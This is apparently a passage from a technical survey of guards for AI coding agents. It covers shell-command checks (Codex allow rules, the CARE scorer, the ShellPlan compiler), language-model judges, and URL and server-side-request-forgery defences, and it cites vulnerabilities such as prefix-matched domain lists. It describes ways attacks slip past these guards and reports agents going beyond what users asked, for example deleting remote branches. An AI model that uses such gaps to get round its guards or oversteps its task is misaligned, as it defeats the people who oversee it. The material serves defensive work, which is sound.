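Codex's read-only sandbox on its own prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 inspection cases. When Li added allow rules for the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 cases matched a rule, and Codex ran those outside the sandbox even though the user had selected read-only mode. In live sessions with such commands, Li found that Codex had not started the sandbox.

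Li classes this as a defect, but OpenAI's documentation defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without a prompt, so at least part of the behaviour is intended. It is still a poor combination, because the rule checks only the first words of a command, which cannot show whether an option writes a file. A developer who allows `sort` to avoid a few prompts also removes the protection that would have contained a mistake with `-o`.

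In the same tests, Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands, which it falls back on when no rule matches, classed 954 of the 968 attack commands as safe. But when Li ran the attack commands in a sandbox that permits changes only in the project directory, none changed a file outside it. The sandbox did not prevent damage inside the project, where the agent was allowed to write.

### What agents write when nobody attacks

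*ParseGap* also includes 60 recorded sessions in which agents repaired faults in real software. The sessions contain 1,457 shell commands, of which 564 only read. Li set the test procedure before running it and applied the read-only policy to six of the guards. Many commands were supposed to change files as part of the repairs, and a guard with this policy should have escalated them.

Codex, Roo Code and Gemini CLI each allowed about 350 commands, and nine of those changed a file. Five of the nine were routine housekeeping, such as Git refreshing its index. The other four were `sed` commands that edited a file in place, and a rule denying `sed`'s in-place option would have stopped them. OpenCode allowed 542 commands, of which 74 changed a file. In 59 of these, the agent used `cat` with a redirection to write a new file, which is an ordinary way for an agent to save its work.

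These error rates are far below those for the 55 inspection cases, which supports the view that a simple rule catches most of what a well-meaning agent writes. But Codex and Continue also escalated many read-only commands. Codex allowed only 333 of the 564, and Continue allowed only 180. Much of this was because Li's narrow list of permitted programs left out `cd`, which began every command in 12 of the sessions. A developer would soon add `cd`, and would then need to handle the relative paths that follow it.

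### Scoring a command instead of allowing or denying it

A guard can add up several signs of danger instead of applying one rule at a time. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, describes a guard that works in four steps.

First, it puts the command into a canonical form without running any of it. It removes wrappers such as `sh -c`, tidies quotation marks and decodes simple disguises. Second, it parses the result with bashlex, a Python library for Bash, and extracts the program names, arguments and redirections. Third, it gives the command four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

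```
score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

The program score depends on the kind of program the command starts, so `ls` gets 0 and a program that formats disks gets 1. The path score depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them. The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous commands, and the structure score comes from constructs such as `eval`. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more.

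The fourth step is for commands in between. CARE denies these too if one of the signs is strong enough by itself, and otherwise sends them to a language model, which allows or denies them.

In one example, an agent uses `rsync` to copy a finished build to another machine. The command gets 0.40 for its program because it is a network transfer, and 0.75 for its pattern because it matches a rule about copying between machines. The other scores are zero, so the weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The language model judged the command safe, and CARE let it run.

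With its published weights, CARE also fails open on unfamiliar programs. It recognises about 250 program names and gives any other program a score of 0.35. If nothing else about the command looks suspicious, the total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and CARE allows it. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.10, which such commands exceed, CARE stopped 96.82% of the harmful commands instead of 75.91%, but it also blocked 23.10% of the safe ones.

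### Results on 549 commands

Liu and colleagues report that in the main test, CARE stopped 167 of 220 harmful commands, a recall of 75.91%, and blocked 3 of 329 safe ones, or 0.91%. Its F1 was 85.64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is the share of blocked commands that were harmful. The best guard built only from static rules reached an F1 of 72.62%, and a list of 22 regular expressions reached 29.46%. A language model that judged every command reached 73.09% but blocked 11.25% of the safe commands.

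Little of CARE's advantage comes from its parser. When Liu and colleagues switched off the parse tree and the structure score, F1 fell by 1.79 percentage points. Removing the program score lowered it by 26.68 points, and removing the path score lowered it by 16.95. Most of the test commands were probably simple enough for a guard to find the program name without a tree, so this doesn't show that guards can do without parsing. But these results do fit those for `sort`. The guard most needs knowledge about programs and files, which the shell's grammar does not contain.

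Liu and colleagues selected most of the test commands from public collections and wrote 42 themselves. They kept variants of the same command from appearing in both the tuning data and the test. But 137 of the harmful commands came from a collection organised by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 92 of CARE's 139 rules come from that catalogue. The static guard that came closest was also their own re-implementation of another group's design.

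CARE did less well on commands from other collections. It blocked 8.13% to 13.04% of the safe commands there, although some had been picked because they look dangerous. On a collection of published exploits, the 22 regular expressions had an F1 of 81.52%, compared with 66.33% for CARE. The exploits tend to use the same few destructive commands, and matching text works best when commands repeat like this.

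Liu and colleagues also measured how much harm remained with each guard in place. A language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers used a sandbox to run the commands each guard let through. With no guard, 74.83% of the commands ran successfully, compared with 52.50% with CARE and 37.33% when CARE blocked all doubtful commands instead of passing some to a language model. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the doubtful cases, which may be why it approved too many of them. Running successfully is only a rough measure of harm, since a command can finish without an error and do little damage.

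### Alarms when harm is rare

Two in five commands in the main test were harmful, but probably very few of the commands an agent writes at work are. The true proportion is unknown, and Liu and colleagues note that it cannot be determined from public collections. If 10 of every 10,000 commands were harmful, CARE, with a recall of 75.91%, would stop 7.6 of them on average and miss 2.4. It would also block 0.91% of the 9,990 safe commands, or about 91. The next table gives the same calculation for other guards in the test.

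| Guard | Harmful commands stopped (of 10) | Harmful commands missed | Safe commands blocked (of 9,990) | Justified alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 7.6 | 2.4 | 91 | 1 in 13 |
| CARE without the language model | 7.6 | 2.4 | 182 | 1 in 25 |
| Best static rules | 5.7 | 4.3 | 30 | 1 in 6 |
| Language model judging every command | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1,124 | 1 in 168 |

Even a false-alarm rate below 1% produces twelve unjustified alarms for every justified one. If CARE's false alarms were as frequent as on the other collections, it would block between 812 and 1,303 safe commands, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be justified.

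The ranking by F1 also reverses. With so few harmful commands, false alarms dominate the score, and F1 falls to about 14% for CARE and about 25% for the best static rules. Their higher F1 does not make the static rules the better guard, since they miss nearly twice as many harmful commands. F1 does not account for the relative harm of a missed deletion and an interrupted task, so a developer has to judge that separately.

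CARE's false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only three blocked commands out of 329. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 2.6%, or roughly 30 to 260 blocked commands per 10,000 safe commands. The best static rules blocked one safe command in the test, so there is little evidence that the two guards differ in false alarms. The difference in recall is much more certain, at 167 harmful commands stopped versus 126.

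## Compiling a command once and running only what was checked

The shell guards tested so far all pass an approved command to a shell, which parses the original text again. Developers can fix each known disagreement between the two parsers, but others may remain undiscovered. ShellPlan, the guard that Li presents in *ParseGap*, turns the command into a structured plan, checks the plan and then runs it itself, without passing the text to a shell.

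The alternative is to make the guard read commands exactly as the shell does. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in the software around agents, says that a command may run without approval only if the guard reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. Joshi's own software, Crewroom, does not meet this requirement.

### Starting a program without a shell

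On Unix-like systems, one program starts another through the `execve` system call. The call takes the path of the program file, a list of arguments and the environment variables. The operating system passes the arguments on unchanged. It doesn't look for operators, quotation marks or wildcards, so a semicolon in an argument is just text. A shell makes the same call after parsing and expanding the command.

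*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a network monitor that starts all its helper programs without a shell, so text from an attacker never reaches one. It also warns that the arguments still need checking, since a well-formed argument may have an effect nobody intended. Some agent tools also avoid the shell. For example, the Go package *shell* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) gives an agent a tool that takes a program and its arguments as a list. This leaves no shell syntax to misread, but the agent loses the pipes, wildcards and variables it is used to writing.

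OpenAI has experimented with keeping the shell but checking commands later. Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* describes a modified Bash that requests permission from a server before each `execve` call. This guard checks the final arguments, already expanded by the same Bash that will use them. But Bash runs built-in commands such as `echo` without that call and opens redirected files itself, so this check alone would miss an `echo` that overwrites `orders.csv`. The modified Bash runs in a sandbox, which could block such a write.

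ShellPlan still accepts commands written in Bash, but it does the shell's work itself.

### From a command to a plan

The compiler accepts only text that fits a small grammar, shown here in simplified form:

```
plan      =  command
          or plan ; plan
          or plan && plan
          or plan || plan
          or plan | plan
command   =  assignments, program, arguments, redirections
argument  =  any mixture of literal text, variables,
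             wildcards and $( plan )
```

The program has to be a literal word, so a command whose name comes from a variable does not compile. A command substitution contains a complete smaller plan, so the checks reach every level of nesting. The grammar has no loops or functions, and the compiler also rejects `cd`, the tilde, lists in braces and a few other common features. ShellPlan escalates any command that doesn't compile, without running any part of it.

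The full Bash language is very hard to parse. Oils' *How to Parse Shell Like a Programming Language* (2019), from a project that is building a Bash-compatible shell, says, "If you can parse shell, then you can implement it!" When Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 65 dangerous Bash commands, its parsing library failed on 11% of them. A guard that accepts only a small grammar avoids most of this difficulty but escalates many harmless commands.

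ShellPlan next compares each command in the plan with the user's policy and with a specification of the program. The specification lists the options the program may receive and how many operands (arguments that are not options, such as file names). ShellPlan escalates anything not listed. Li wrote specifications for 20 utilities, including `grep`, `sort`, `find` and `sed`, and for six read-only Git subcommands.

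Two of these programs need more than a list of options. ShellPlan checks each `sed` script by running it in `sed` itself with no input, using an option that makes `sed` reject scripts that read or write other files or start programs. It uses the same option when it runs the script on real files. This avoids the need for a second parser, which could interpret a script differently from `sed`.

A Git repository's settings can name programs for Git to start, even when the user only wants to view information. ShellPlan reads those settings first and starts Git only if all of them are on a list of harmless settings. Joshi sets similar conditions for treating a command such as `git status` as read-only. For instance, the command may not include an option that points Git to other settings, and it may not also change the directory.

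Once a plan passes, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards, opens the redirected files and connects the pipes. It then checks the options and operands again, because the final words may differ from the ones it first approved. It refuses to start a program file inside the project, since a repository could contain its own file called `grep`. Finally, it launches each program through `execve`, except `echo` and `pwd`, which it runs internally.

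ShellPlan never switches a sandbox on or off. An approval therefore cannot remove protection, as an allow rule did in Codex.

Removing the second parse was not enough by itself. An early prototype without the specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 inspection cases from the previous section, while the finished version allowed none. For an agent that makes honest mistakes, the specifications for `sort` and `sed` probably matter more than the absence of a shell.

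### An allowed command and an escalated one

Suppose the online shop's agent works under a read-only policy, and the environment variable `dir` contains `old logs`. The agent looks for refunds in the old logs:

```
grep -n "refund" "$dir"/*.log | sort
```

This compiles to a pipe between two commands, `grep` with three arguments and `sort` with none. The policy permits both programs, and neither command has an option or redirection that writes a file. The third argument of `grep` still contains a variable and a wildcard.

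ShellPlan then expands that argument into `old logs/feb.log` and `old logs/jan.log`, checks `grep`'s arguments again, and starts `grep` with four arguments. The space in the directory name doesn't cause a problem because nothing splits the words again.

Next, the agent writes `uniq codes.txt unique.txt` to remove repeated lines from a list of discount codes. The policy permits `uniq`, and the command compiles. But `uniq` writes its output to the second file if one is named, so its specification permits at most one operand. ShellPlan escalates the command with a reason code for too many operands, and no file changes. The agent can run `uniq codes.txt` and read the result, or ask for permission to write.

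The check after expansion catches options hidden in a variable, as in the earlier example `sort $opts names.csv`. ShellPlan expands the variable, finds the `-o`, and refuses to run `sort`. Earlier commands in the same chain may already have run, though, so the refusal can leave a task half finished.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

Li states two theorems about ShellPlan, and the preprint sketches their proofs.

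The first, called single interpretation, limits what ShellPlan starts. If it escalates a command, it runs no part of that command and opens none of the files the command redirects to. It may run only its own fixed, read-only checks of `sed` and Git. If it approves the command, every process it creates directly is either one of those checks or a command from the plan that has passed all its checks. No part of the original text goes to a shell. The proof is by induction on how deeply plans nest, because each substitution contains a strictly smaller plan.

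This theorem assumes that the code matches the formal model, but it doesn't depend on how `grep` or `sort` behaves or require ShellPlan to read a command as Bash would. If ShellPlan misreads a command, the output can be wrong, but the plan that runs is still the plan that passed, whereas a misreading by an ordinary guard can let something run that nobody approved.

The other theorem, called effect containment, limits which processes run and which files change. It applies when every program in the plan has a specification. The only files written are then permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` makes, and the index that Git refreshes during `git status` or `git diff`. Two assumptions support it:

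- The inherited environment variables are trustworthy, and so are the programs and settings outside the project.
- Each specified program reads its options as the specification describes and, with approved arguments, writes no other files and starts no programs except helpers named in trusted settings.

Li tested parts of the second assumption. For all 1,213 options checked, the specifications matched the real programs on whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. Li also tried all 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands, and none made Git start an outside program. These results hold for the versions tested, but a later release of `grep` or Git could add an option or change a default.

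The effect-containment theorem does not cover programs that run a project's own code. A developer can permit `make` or pytest, a Python test runner, and ShellPlan will launch them without a shell. Their effects then depend on the Makefile or the tests. When Li added pytest to a policy that allowed no writes, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan approved broke the policy, and all 44 were pytest runs.

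Li also leaves secrecy out of scope. Neither theorem rules out an approved `cat` reading a private key outside the project. A developer who worries about this has to hide such files another way, such as with a sandbox.

### A benchmark with ten models

Li compared four arrangements by giving the same 19 tasks to agents built on ten language models. Nine of the tasks contained a hidden attack, six were standard development work, and four called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Escalated commands did not run because no person was there to approve them, but the agent could try another command or use a separate tool for reading files.

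| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack and delayed the agents very little, but it made more benign tasks fail than any other guard. The 90 attack runs repeat nine tasks with ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate tasks would be. Even if the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for ShellPlan and the judge overlap, since ShellPlan's reaches 4.1% and the judge's starts at 3.1%. In a larger test with 25 attack tasks, none of 250 attacks succeeded against ShellPlan, while 146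 succeeded without a guard. Li ran that comparison in two separate batches and did not include the judge.

The lost tasks were spread unevenly across the ten models. Six of the models were large, recent ones from commercial laboratories, and the other four were smaller, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Benign tasks completed | Six frontier models | Four smaller models |
|---|---|---|
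| Standard, no guard | 36 of 36 | 17 of 24 |
| Standard, ShellPlan | 36 of 36 | 13 of 24 |
| Unsupported syntax, no guard | 24 of 24 | 16 of 16 |
| Unsupported syntax, ShellPlan | 20 of 24 | 5 of 16 |

Agents completed 19 fewer tasks with ShellPlan, and the smaller models accounted for 15 of those. ShellPlan escalated the agent's first command in all 40 unsupported-syntax runs, so the outcome depended on what the agent did next. The frontier models usually found another way to write the command or used the file-reading tool, but the smaller models often did neither. The smaller models' loss of four standard tasks could be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.125).

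The strict grammar may thus cause very little trouble for a developer who uses a frontier model. But only four of the 19 tasks required an agent to work around it, and Li designed those four to do so. Recorded sessions give a better idea of how often agents write something that ShellPlan cannot compile.

### Recorded sessions and the differences from Bash

After committing to the predictions, Li also ran ShellPlan on the 60 recorded sessions described in the previous section. Of the sessions, 48 came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for agents to repair. The other 12 came from OpenHands, an open-source agent working on a similar collection.

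In the SWE-bench sessions, ShellPlan approved 343 of the 456 read-only commands (75%), about as many as Codex's guard did. In the OpenHands sessions, it approved none of the 108 read-only commands, because every command began with `cd`. Across both groups, `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only commands that were escalated.

Li suggests adding a specification for `nl`, which is easy, and having the compiler track the current directory, which is harder because every later relative path depends on that directory.

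In the same sessions, ShellPlan also approved five Git commands that refreshed the index. None of the 348 approved commands changed anything else. Li removed repeats from the approved commands, which happened to leave 343 again, and ran those in both ShellPlan and Bash, with identical output every time.

The results were less clean on NL2Bash, a broader collection that pairs English requests with commands people wrote. Many of these commands use more of the shell than an agent's usual `grep`. ShellPlan approved 434 of the 1,523 commands. Most of those gave the same output as in Bash, but five stopped partway with an error and one produced a different result, so Li's prediction of no mismatches was wrong.

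The mismatch concerns what a command inside a substitution receives as input. In Bash, this line prints `test=hello world`:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

ShellPlan prints only `test=`, because it gives the `cat` in the substitution an empty input instead of the text from the pipe. An audit also found that Bash prints two slashes at the start of an unusual directory path, while ShellPlan prints one. In both cases ShellPlan parsed the command correctly but ran it differently from Bash, so implementing a shell takes more than parsing commands correctly.

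Neither mismatch makes ShellPlan write a file or start a program that it hasn't checked, but wrong output can still mislead an agent. For example, an agent that receives an empty answer may conclude that a file contains no refunds and act on that.

### The state of the evidence

Li presented ShellPlan in a single-author preprint in November 2026 and also designed its tests. No one else appears to have published a test of ShellPlan or a reply to the preprint. Li plans to release the code and the full proofs after publication, once the vendors have had 90 days to repair the faults that *ParseGap* reports. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether the code matches the formal model.

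Li's own reviews suggest how hard that is to achieve. Two rounds on earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security. In the third round, none of 21 active attacks worked in the read-only modes, but with writing allowed, ShellPlan failed to recognise one specially prepared kind of Git directory and let commands change the settings inside it. Repeated review is a sensible way to develop a guard, but these results also suggest that other reviewers might find more faults.

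So far, ShellPlan is mainly a guard for commands that read files. When set to allow writing inside the project, it approved at most 4 of 20 test commands that changed ordinary project files, while Codex's sandbox for project writing allowed all 20. Part of the gap may come from the rules used in ShellPlan's test, which denied some programs outright, such as `rm`. An agent using ShellPlan would need a separate editing tool for most of its work.

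Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, in place of Codex's own shell tool. ShellPlan escalated all five attacks on a read-only project that had succeeded against the usual set-up. It ran as an unprivileged user but outside Codex's sandbox, so a developer who installs it this way has to provide limits for it. The trial also revealed a problem in Codex that a guard on the agent's commands cannot prevent. As Codex started up, it ran Git to look at the repository, and Git ran a program named in the repository's settings before the model had proposed anything.

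### A language model as the judge

The six-second delay in the benchmark is specific to the judge Li used, a general model on a remote server. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models built for such decisions, and one had a median delay of 120 milliseconds. With examples written into the rules, it caught 98.2% of violations and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, and the test actions were synthetic. Still, a judge can evidently be fast enough for everyday use, though 120 milliseconds is roughly a hundred times ShellPlan's delay for a whole task.

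To save time, the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* checks actions in two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

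Unlike ShellPlan, a judge tries to determine whether a command is what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set out to delete branches on the remote server. Any parser would read that command correctly, but the evidence of whether the user meant the remote branches too is in the conversation, which ShellPlan never reads. A judge can also consider a script that the agent wrote a few steps earlier and is now about to run, whereas ShellPlan escalates every command that runs Python or another interpreter.

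A judge's verdicts carry no guarantee, however. OpenAI uses one in Codex to review actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. They also found ways to mislead it and do not expect systems of this kind to provide "deterministic guarantees". ShellPlan gives the same verdict for the same command, policy and machine state, and persuasive text in the conversation cannot change it.

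### After an escalation

The score of 0 out of 90 in Li's benchmark depends on treating escalation as refusal. In ordinary use, escalation often means asking a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among their prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

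The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that a guard that escalates every `cd` would quickly use up a person's attention. These figures are weaker evidence because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, and because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the judge the default.

A developer could therefore run ShellPlan first and send a judge only the commands it escalates. Most simple reads would then pass in about a millisecond. But if the judge approves a command that ShellPlan could not compile, only a shell can run it, and the shell will parse it again. These commands have the syntax that is hardest to interpret, and neither theorem applies to them. They need a sandbox more than any others, and should run in one even after the judge approves them.

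## URLs and HTTP requests: where a request goes and what it does

A sandbox can protect local files from a command that a guard wrongly allowed, but it can't undo a request that has already reached someone else's server. Agents send requests constantly, to read documentation, look up an order or restart a website. A guard has to work out which machine will receive each request and what that machine will do with it.

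### The parts of a URL

Suppose an agent at the online shop fetches an order from the shop's own server:

`https://ana@api.shop.example:8443/orders/17?format=csv#total`

| Part | In this URL | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Selects the protocol |
| User information | `ana` | Logs in to the server, sometimes with a password too |
| Host | `api.shop.example` | Names the server |
| Port | `8443` | Selects a service on the server (443 by default for `https`) |
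| Path | `/orders/17` | Identifies something on the server |
| Query | `format=csv` | Adds parameters |
| Fragment | `total` | Points to a place in the result, and never leaves the client |

This division comes from RFC 3986, *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), an internet standard whose grammar lets software find the common parts of a URL without knowing the rules of every scheme. The scheme still matters to a guard. In a `mailto` link, for example, the internet address comes in the middle, after a person's name (text/plain, *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison*, 2026). Many programs therefore block all but a few popular schemes. A guard on an agent can usually accept only `https`, perhaps with an exception for test servers on the developer's own machine.

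Software has to split a URL into its parts before decoding any characters. An agent searching for "R&D" writes the query as `q=R%26D`, because a plain `&` separates parameters. A guard that decodes the whole URL first will parse this as a search for "R" and a separate parameter called "D". The same mistake elsewhere in a URL can move the boundary of the host, so the security section of RFC 3986 requires applications to split first.

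Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, which advises developers on showing URLs to people, states that most parts of a URL should have no bearing on security decisions. For a person deciding whether to trust a website, the host is almost the only part that matters. An agent can also send data out in the path or query, so a rule about which hosts it may contact also limits who may receive that data.

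### Why a prefix is not a host

The shop lets its agent read a payment company's documentation at `docs.example.com` without approval, but a person must approve access to any other outside address. The table compares two text rules with a rule that parses the URL and checks the host.

| URL | Actual host | Starts with `https://docs.example.com` | Contains `docs.example.com` | Host equals `docs.example.com` |
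|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/refunds` | `docs.example.com` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `https://docs.example.com.example.net/refunds` | `docs.example.com.example.net` | False allow | False allow | Ask |
| `https://docs.example.com@example.net/refunds` | `example.net` | False allow | False allow | Ask |
| `https://example.net/go?to=docs.example.com` | `example.net` | Ask | False allow | Ask |
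| `https://Docs.Example.com/refunds` | `docs.example.com` | False alarm | False alarm | Allow |

Domain names are hierarchical from right to left, so whoever owns `example.net` controls every name that ends in `.example.net`. An agent can encounter a name like the one in the second row even when there is no attack, because some content-delivery networks name a customer's copy of a site this way. In the third row, everything before the `@` is user information. RFC 3986 warns that such addresses mislead people, and describes them as an attack on the reader's assumptions about URLs rather than on the software. A guard that compares prefixes relies on the same assumptions.

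Adding a slash to the end of the prefix would prevent both of its false allows, since the host and port end at the next slash. The rule would still raise a false alarm if the agent used capitals or wrote out the default port, and it couldn't cover a site's subdomains.

OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-24052, reports that Claude Code's web-fetching tool tested only whether an address started with a name on its list of trusted domains. Someone could register a longer domain with the same beginning, and Claude Code might then send requests there, possibly with private data, without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 1.0.111, and the entry was published on 3 February 2026.

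LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, made the same comparison in a crawler that follows links from a starting page. An option, on by default, is meant to keep the crawler on the same site. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), the crawler could still follow a link to any address that began with the same characters as the starting page's address, until LangChain's developers fixed this in version 1.1.14.

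A rule on parsed parts can be short:

```
EXACT   = { "docs.example.com" }
PARENTS = { "shop.example" }          # this host and its subdomains
PORTS   = { 443, 8443 }

judge(text):
    url = parse(text)                 # with the client's own parser
    if parsing failed or the parser reported any error:
        return ASK
    if url.scheme is not "https":
        return ASK
    if url has a user name or password:
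        return ASK
    if url.port is not in PORTS:      # 443 if the URL gives none
        return ASK
    if url.host is in EXACT or in PARENTS:
        return ALLOW
    for each parent in PARENTS:
        if url.host ends with "." + parent:
            return ALLOW
    return ASK
```

Without the dot in the last test, the guard would accept `workshop.example`, which ends in `shop.example` but may belong to anyone. Trusting every subdomain is unwise if the domain's owner gives customers their own subdomains, because the agent could then send data to any of those customers.

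The rule escalates the order request above because of `ana@` in the URL. The agent can put the login in a header (one of the named fields that accompany an HTTP request) instead.

### A parsed URL turned back into text

A guard can parse a URL correctly and then mishandle the result. The Python library browser-use lets a language model operate a web browser, and developers can give it a list of allowed domains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*, an entry for CVE-2025-47241, includes the code that checks this list. The check used Python's standard parser, but it took the whole authority, the part of the URL containing the user information, host and port. To remove the port, it kept only the text before the first colon.

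A colon can also separate a user name from a password. In a URL with both, the check compared the user name with the list of allowed domains and ignored the real host. Cutting at the colon would also have caused false alarms, because IPv6 addresses contain colons. Python's parser provides the host as a separate field, so the developers didn't need to cut anything. The check correctly required a dot before a parent domain, but it applied this rule to the wrong string.

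GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) credits ARIMLABS.AI, whose researchers found the fault by reading the source code. Version 0.1.45 fixes it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) rates its severity as medium, at 4.0, while the metrics in OSV's entry give a critical score of 9.3.

### Two standards for one address

Browsers mostly follow the URL standard published by the WHATWG, a group that maintains standards for browsers, rather than RFC 3986. The WHATWG updates its standard continually. RFC 3986 gives a grammar for valid addresses and leaves much of the handling of invalid ones to each developer. The WHATWG standard gives an algorithm that also parses many invalid addresses, because browsers have to handle whatever people type or put in web pages. The algorithm can report a "validation error" and still produce a result.

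| In an `https` URL | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| A backslash | Invalid | Counts as a forward slash |
| A tab or line break | Invalid | The parser removes it |
| A name directly after `https:`, with no slashes | A path, with no host | Usually a host |
| A host that is one long number | An ordinary name | An IPv4 address |

Two parsers can find different hosts in the same URL if it contains a backslash. Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, describes how a parser that treats the backslash as a slash can end the host earlier than one that treats it as an ordinary character.

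Guards and clients often follow different standards. *yoU aRe a Liar* (Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos) reports that most browsers follow the WHATWG standard, while other libraries and command-line tools tend to follow the RFC. A guard written in Python may therefore check a URL under one standard before a browser opens it under the other.

Ajmani and colleagues compared eight parsers using 1,445 URLs from the parsers' own test suites and found 4,262 inconsistencies. Of these, 56% were in the scheme, host or port, the parts a host rule depends on. A guard and a client can disagree even if they use the same programming language. Two popular Python parsers, urllib and urllib3, gave different results for 81 of the 150 URLs from urllib3's tests. As with the SQL test suites, an agent's ordinary input would cause far fewer disagreements.

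Some disagreements between URL parsers send a request to the wrong machine. In *Equivocal URLs*, Reynolds, Bates and Bailey (2022) found that every widely used parser they examined departed from the standards, and that a single URL could make clients with different parsers contact different hosts. They used such URLs to get past Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that classify addresses as safe or harmful. Like an agent's guard, these services judge an address that another program will open.

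Kallus and Smith (2023) used generated URLs to compare several Python URL parsers automatically. They found numerous bugs, including some in Python's standard library and in the most-downloaded package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software.

The cleanest solution is for the guard and the client to share a parser. The developers of curl, a widely used program and library for web requests, made this easier in 2018 by letting other software call the library's URL parser. *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022) explains that an application that uses the library for its requests can then parse URLs exactly as the library does.

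Sharing a parser is harder when the client is a browser. The guard can use a library that follows the WHATWG standard, escalate any URL that produces a validation error, then build a new URL from the parsed parts for the browser to open. These steps remove the unusual characters that parsers tend to interpret differently, and they rarely hinder a well-meaning agent. Developers shouldn't rely on the parser for strict validation. Snell (2026), commenting on a proposed change to the WHATWG standard, argued that further validation belongs in the application, not the parser.

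### From a name to a machine

A correctly identified host is still only a name, which the client must look up in the domain name system (DNS) to get one or more numerical addresses before it can connect. The domain's owner chooses those addresses and can point a public name at a private machine.

Private addresses matter because servers inside a company often trust requests from their own network. The agent's machine also has a special address for itself, called localhost. Many cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed address, where a program can obtain credentials for the cloud account. An attack that gets a server to request such an address is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

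A guard can prevent most of this by following these steps:

1. Parse the URL and apply the host rule.
2. Look up the name once, and stop if the lookup fails.
3. Check every returned address against the ranges for private, local and other reserved addresses.
4. Connect to one of the checked addresses without another lookup. Keep the original name for the request and for checking the server's certificate.
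5. Turn off automatic redirects. If the server redirects the request, start again at step 1 with the new URL, up to a fixed number of times.

Several agent tools left out one or more of these steps. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535*, a guard in the Python package praisonaiagents never looked up hostnames, so it recognised a private address only if the URL contained the address itself. An earlier fix had enabled it to recognise more ways of writing such addresses, but an ordinary hostname that led to a private address still passed. According to a comment in the code, the guard did check where hostnames led, so a developer reading it could easily have relied on a protection that didn't exist.

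SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-75856* reports that CodeWhale's fetch tool looked up hostnames but let the request continue if the lookup failed. The developers assumed that the request would fail too, but it could succeed because the client repeated the lookup and might get an answer. This can also happen by accident when a DNS server is briefly overloaded, which is a good reason to block the request whenever the first lookup fails.

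Two successful lookups of the same hostname can return different addresses. Large sites vary their addresses to spread traffic, and an attacker can return a public address for the check and a private one for the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) describes this weakness in a LangChain function that fetched images to work out how many tokens they would use. The function only measured the image and never returned what it had fetched, which limited the harm, but an attacker might still have learned whether an internal service was running.

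Requiring `https` limits the damage from rebinding. The private machine normally has no valid certificate for the public name, so a client that checks certificates closes the connection before it sends the request. Many internal services, including the usual metadata services, use plain `http`, and a guard that permits it loses this protection.

The address check should compare addresses as numbers. RFC 3986's security section advises converting an address to a number before filtering it, because system software accepts several unusual spellings of an address. A check on the opening digits would miss some private addresses and block some public ones. For example, addresses from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255 are private, but most other addresses that start with 172 are public.

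Blocking every private address would hinder a coding agent, which often starts a website on its own machine and fetches a page to see whether it works. The developer can allow localhost on one port while the guard still blocks the database and other services on the same machine.

### Redirects and proxies

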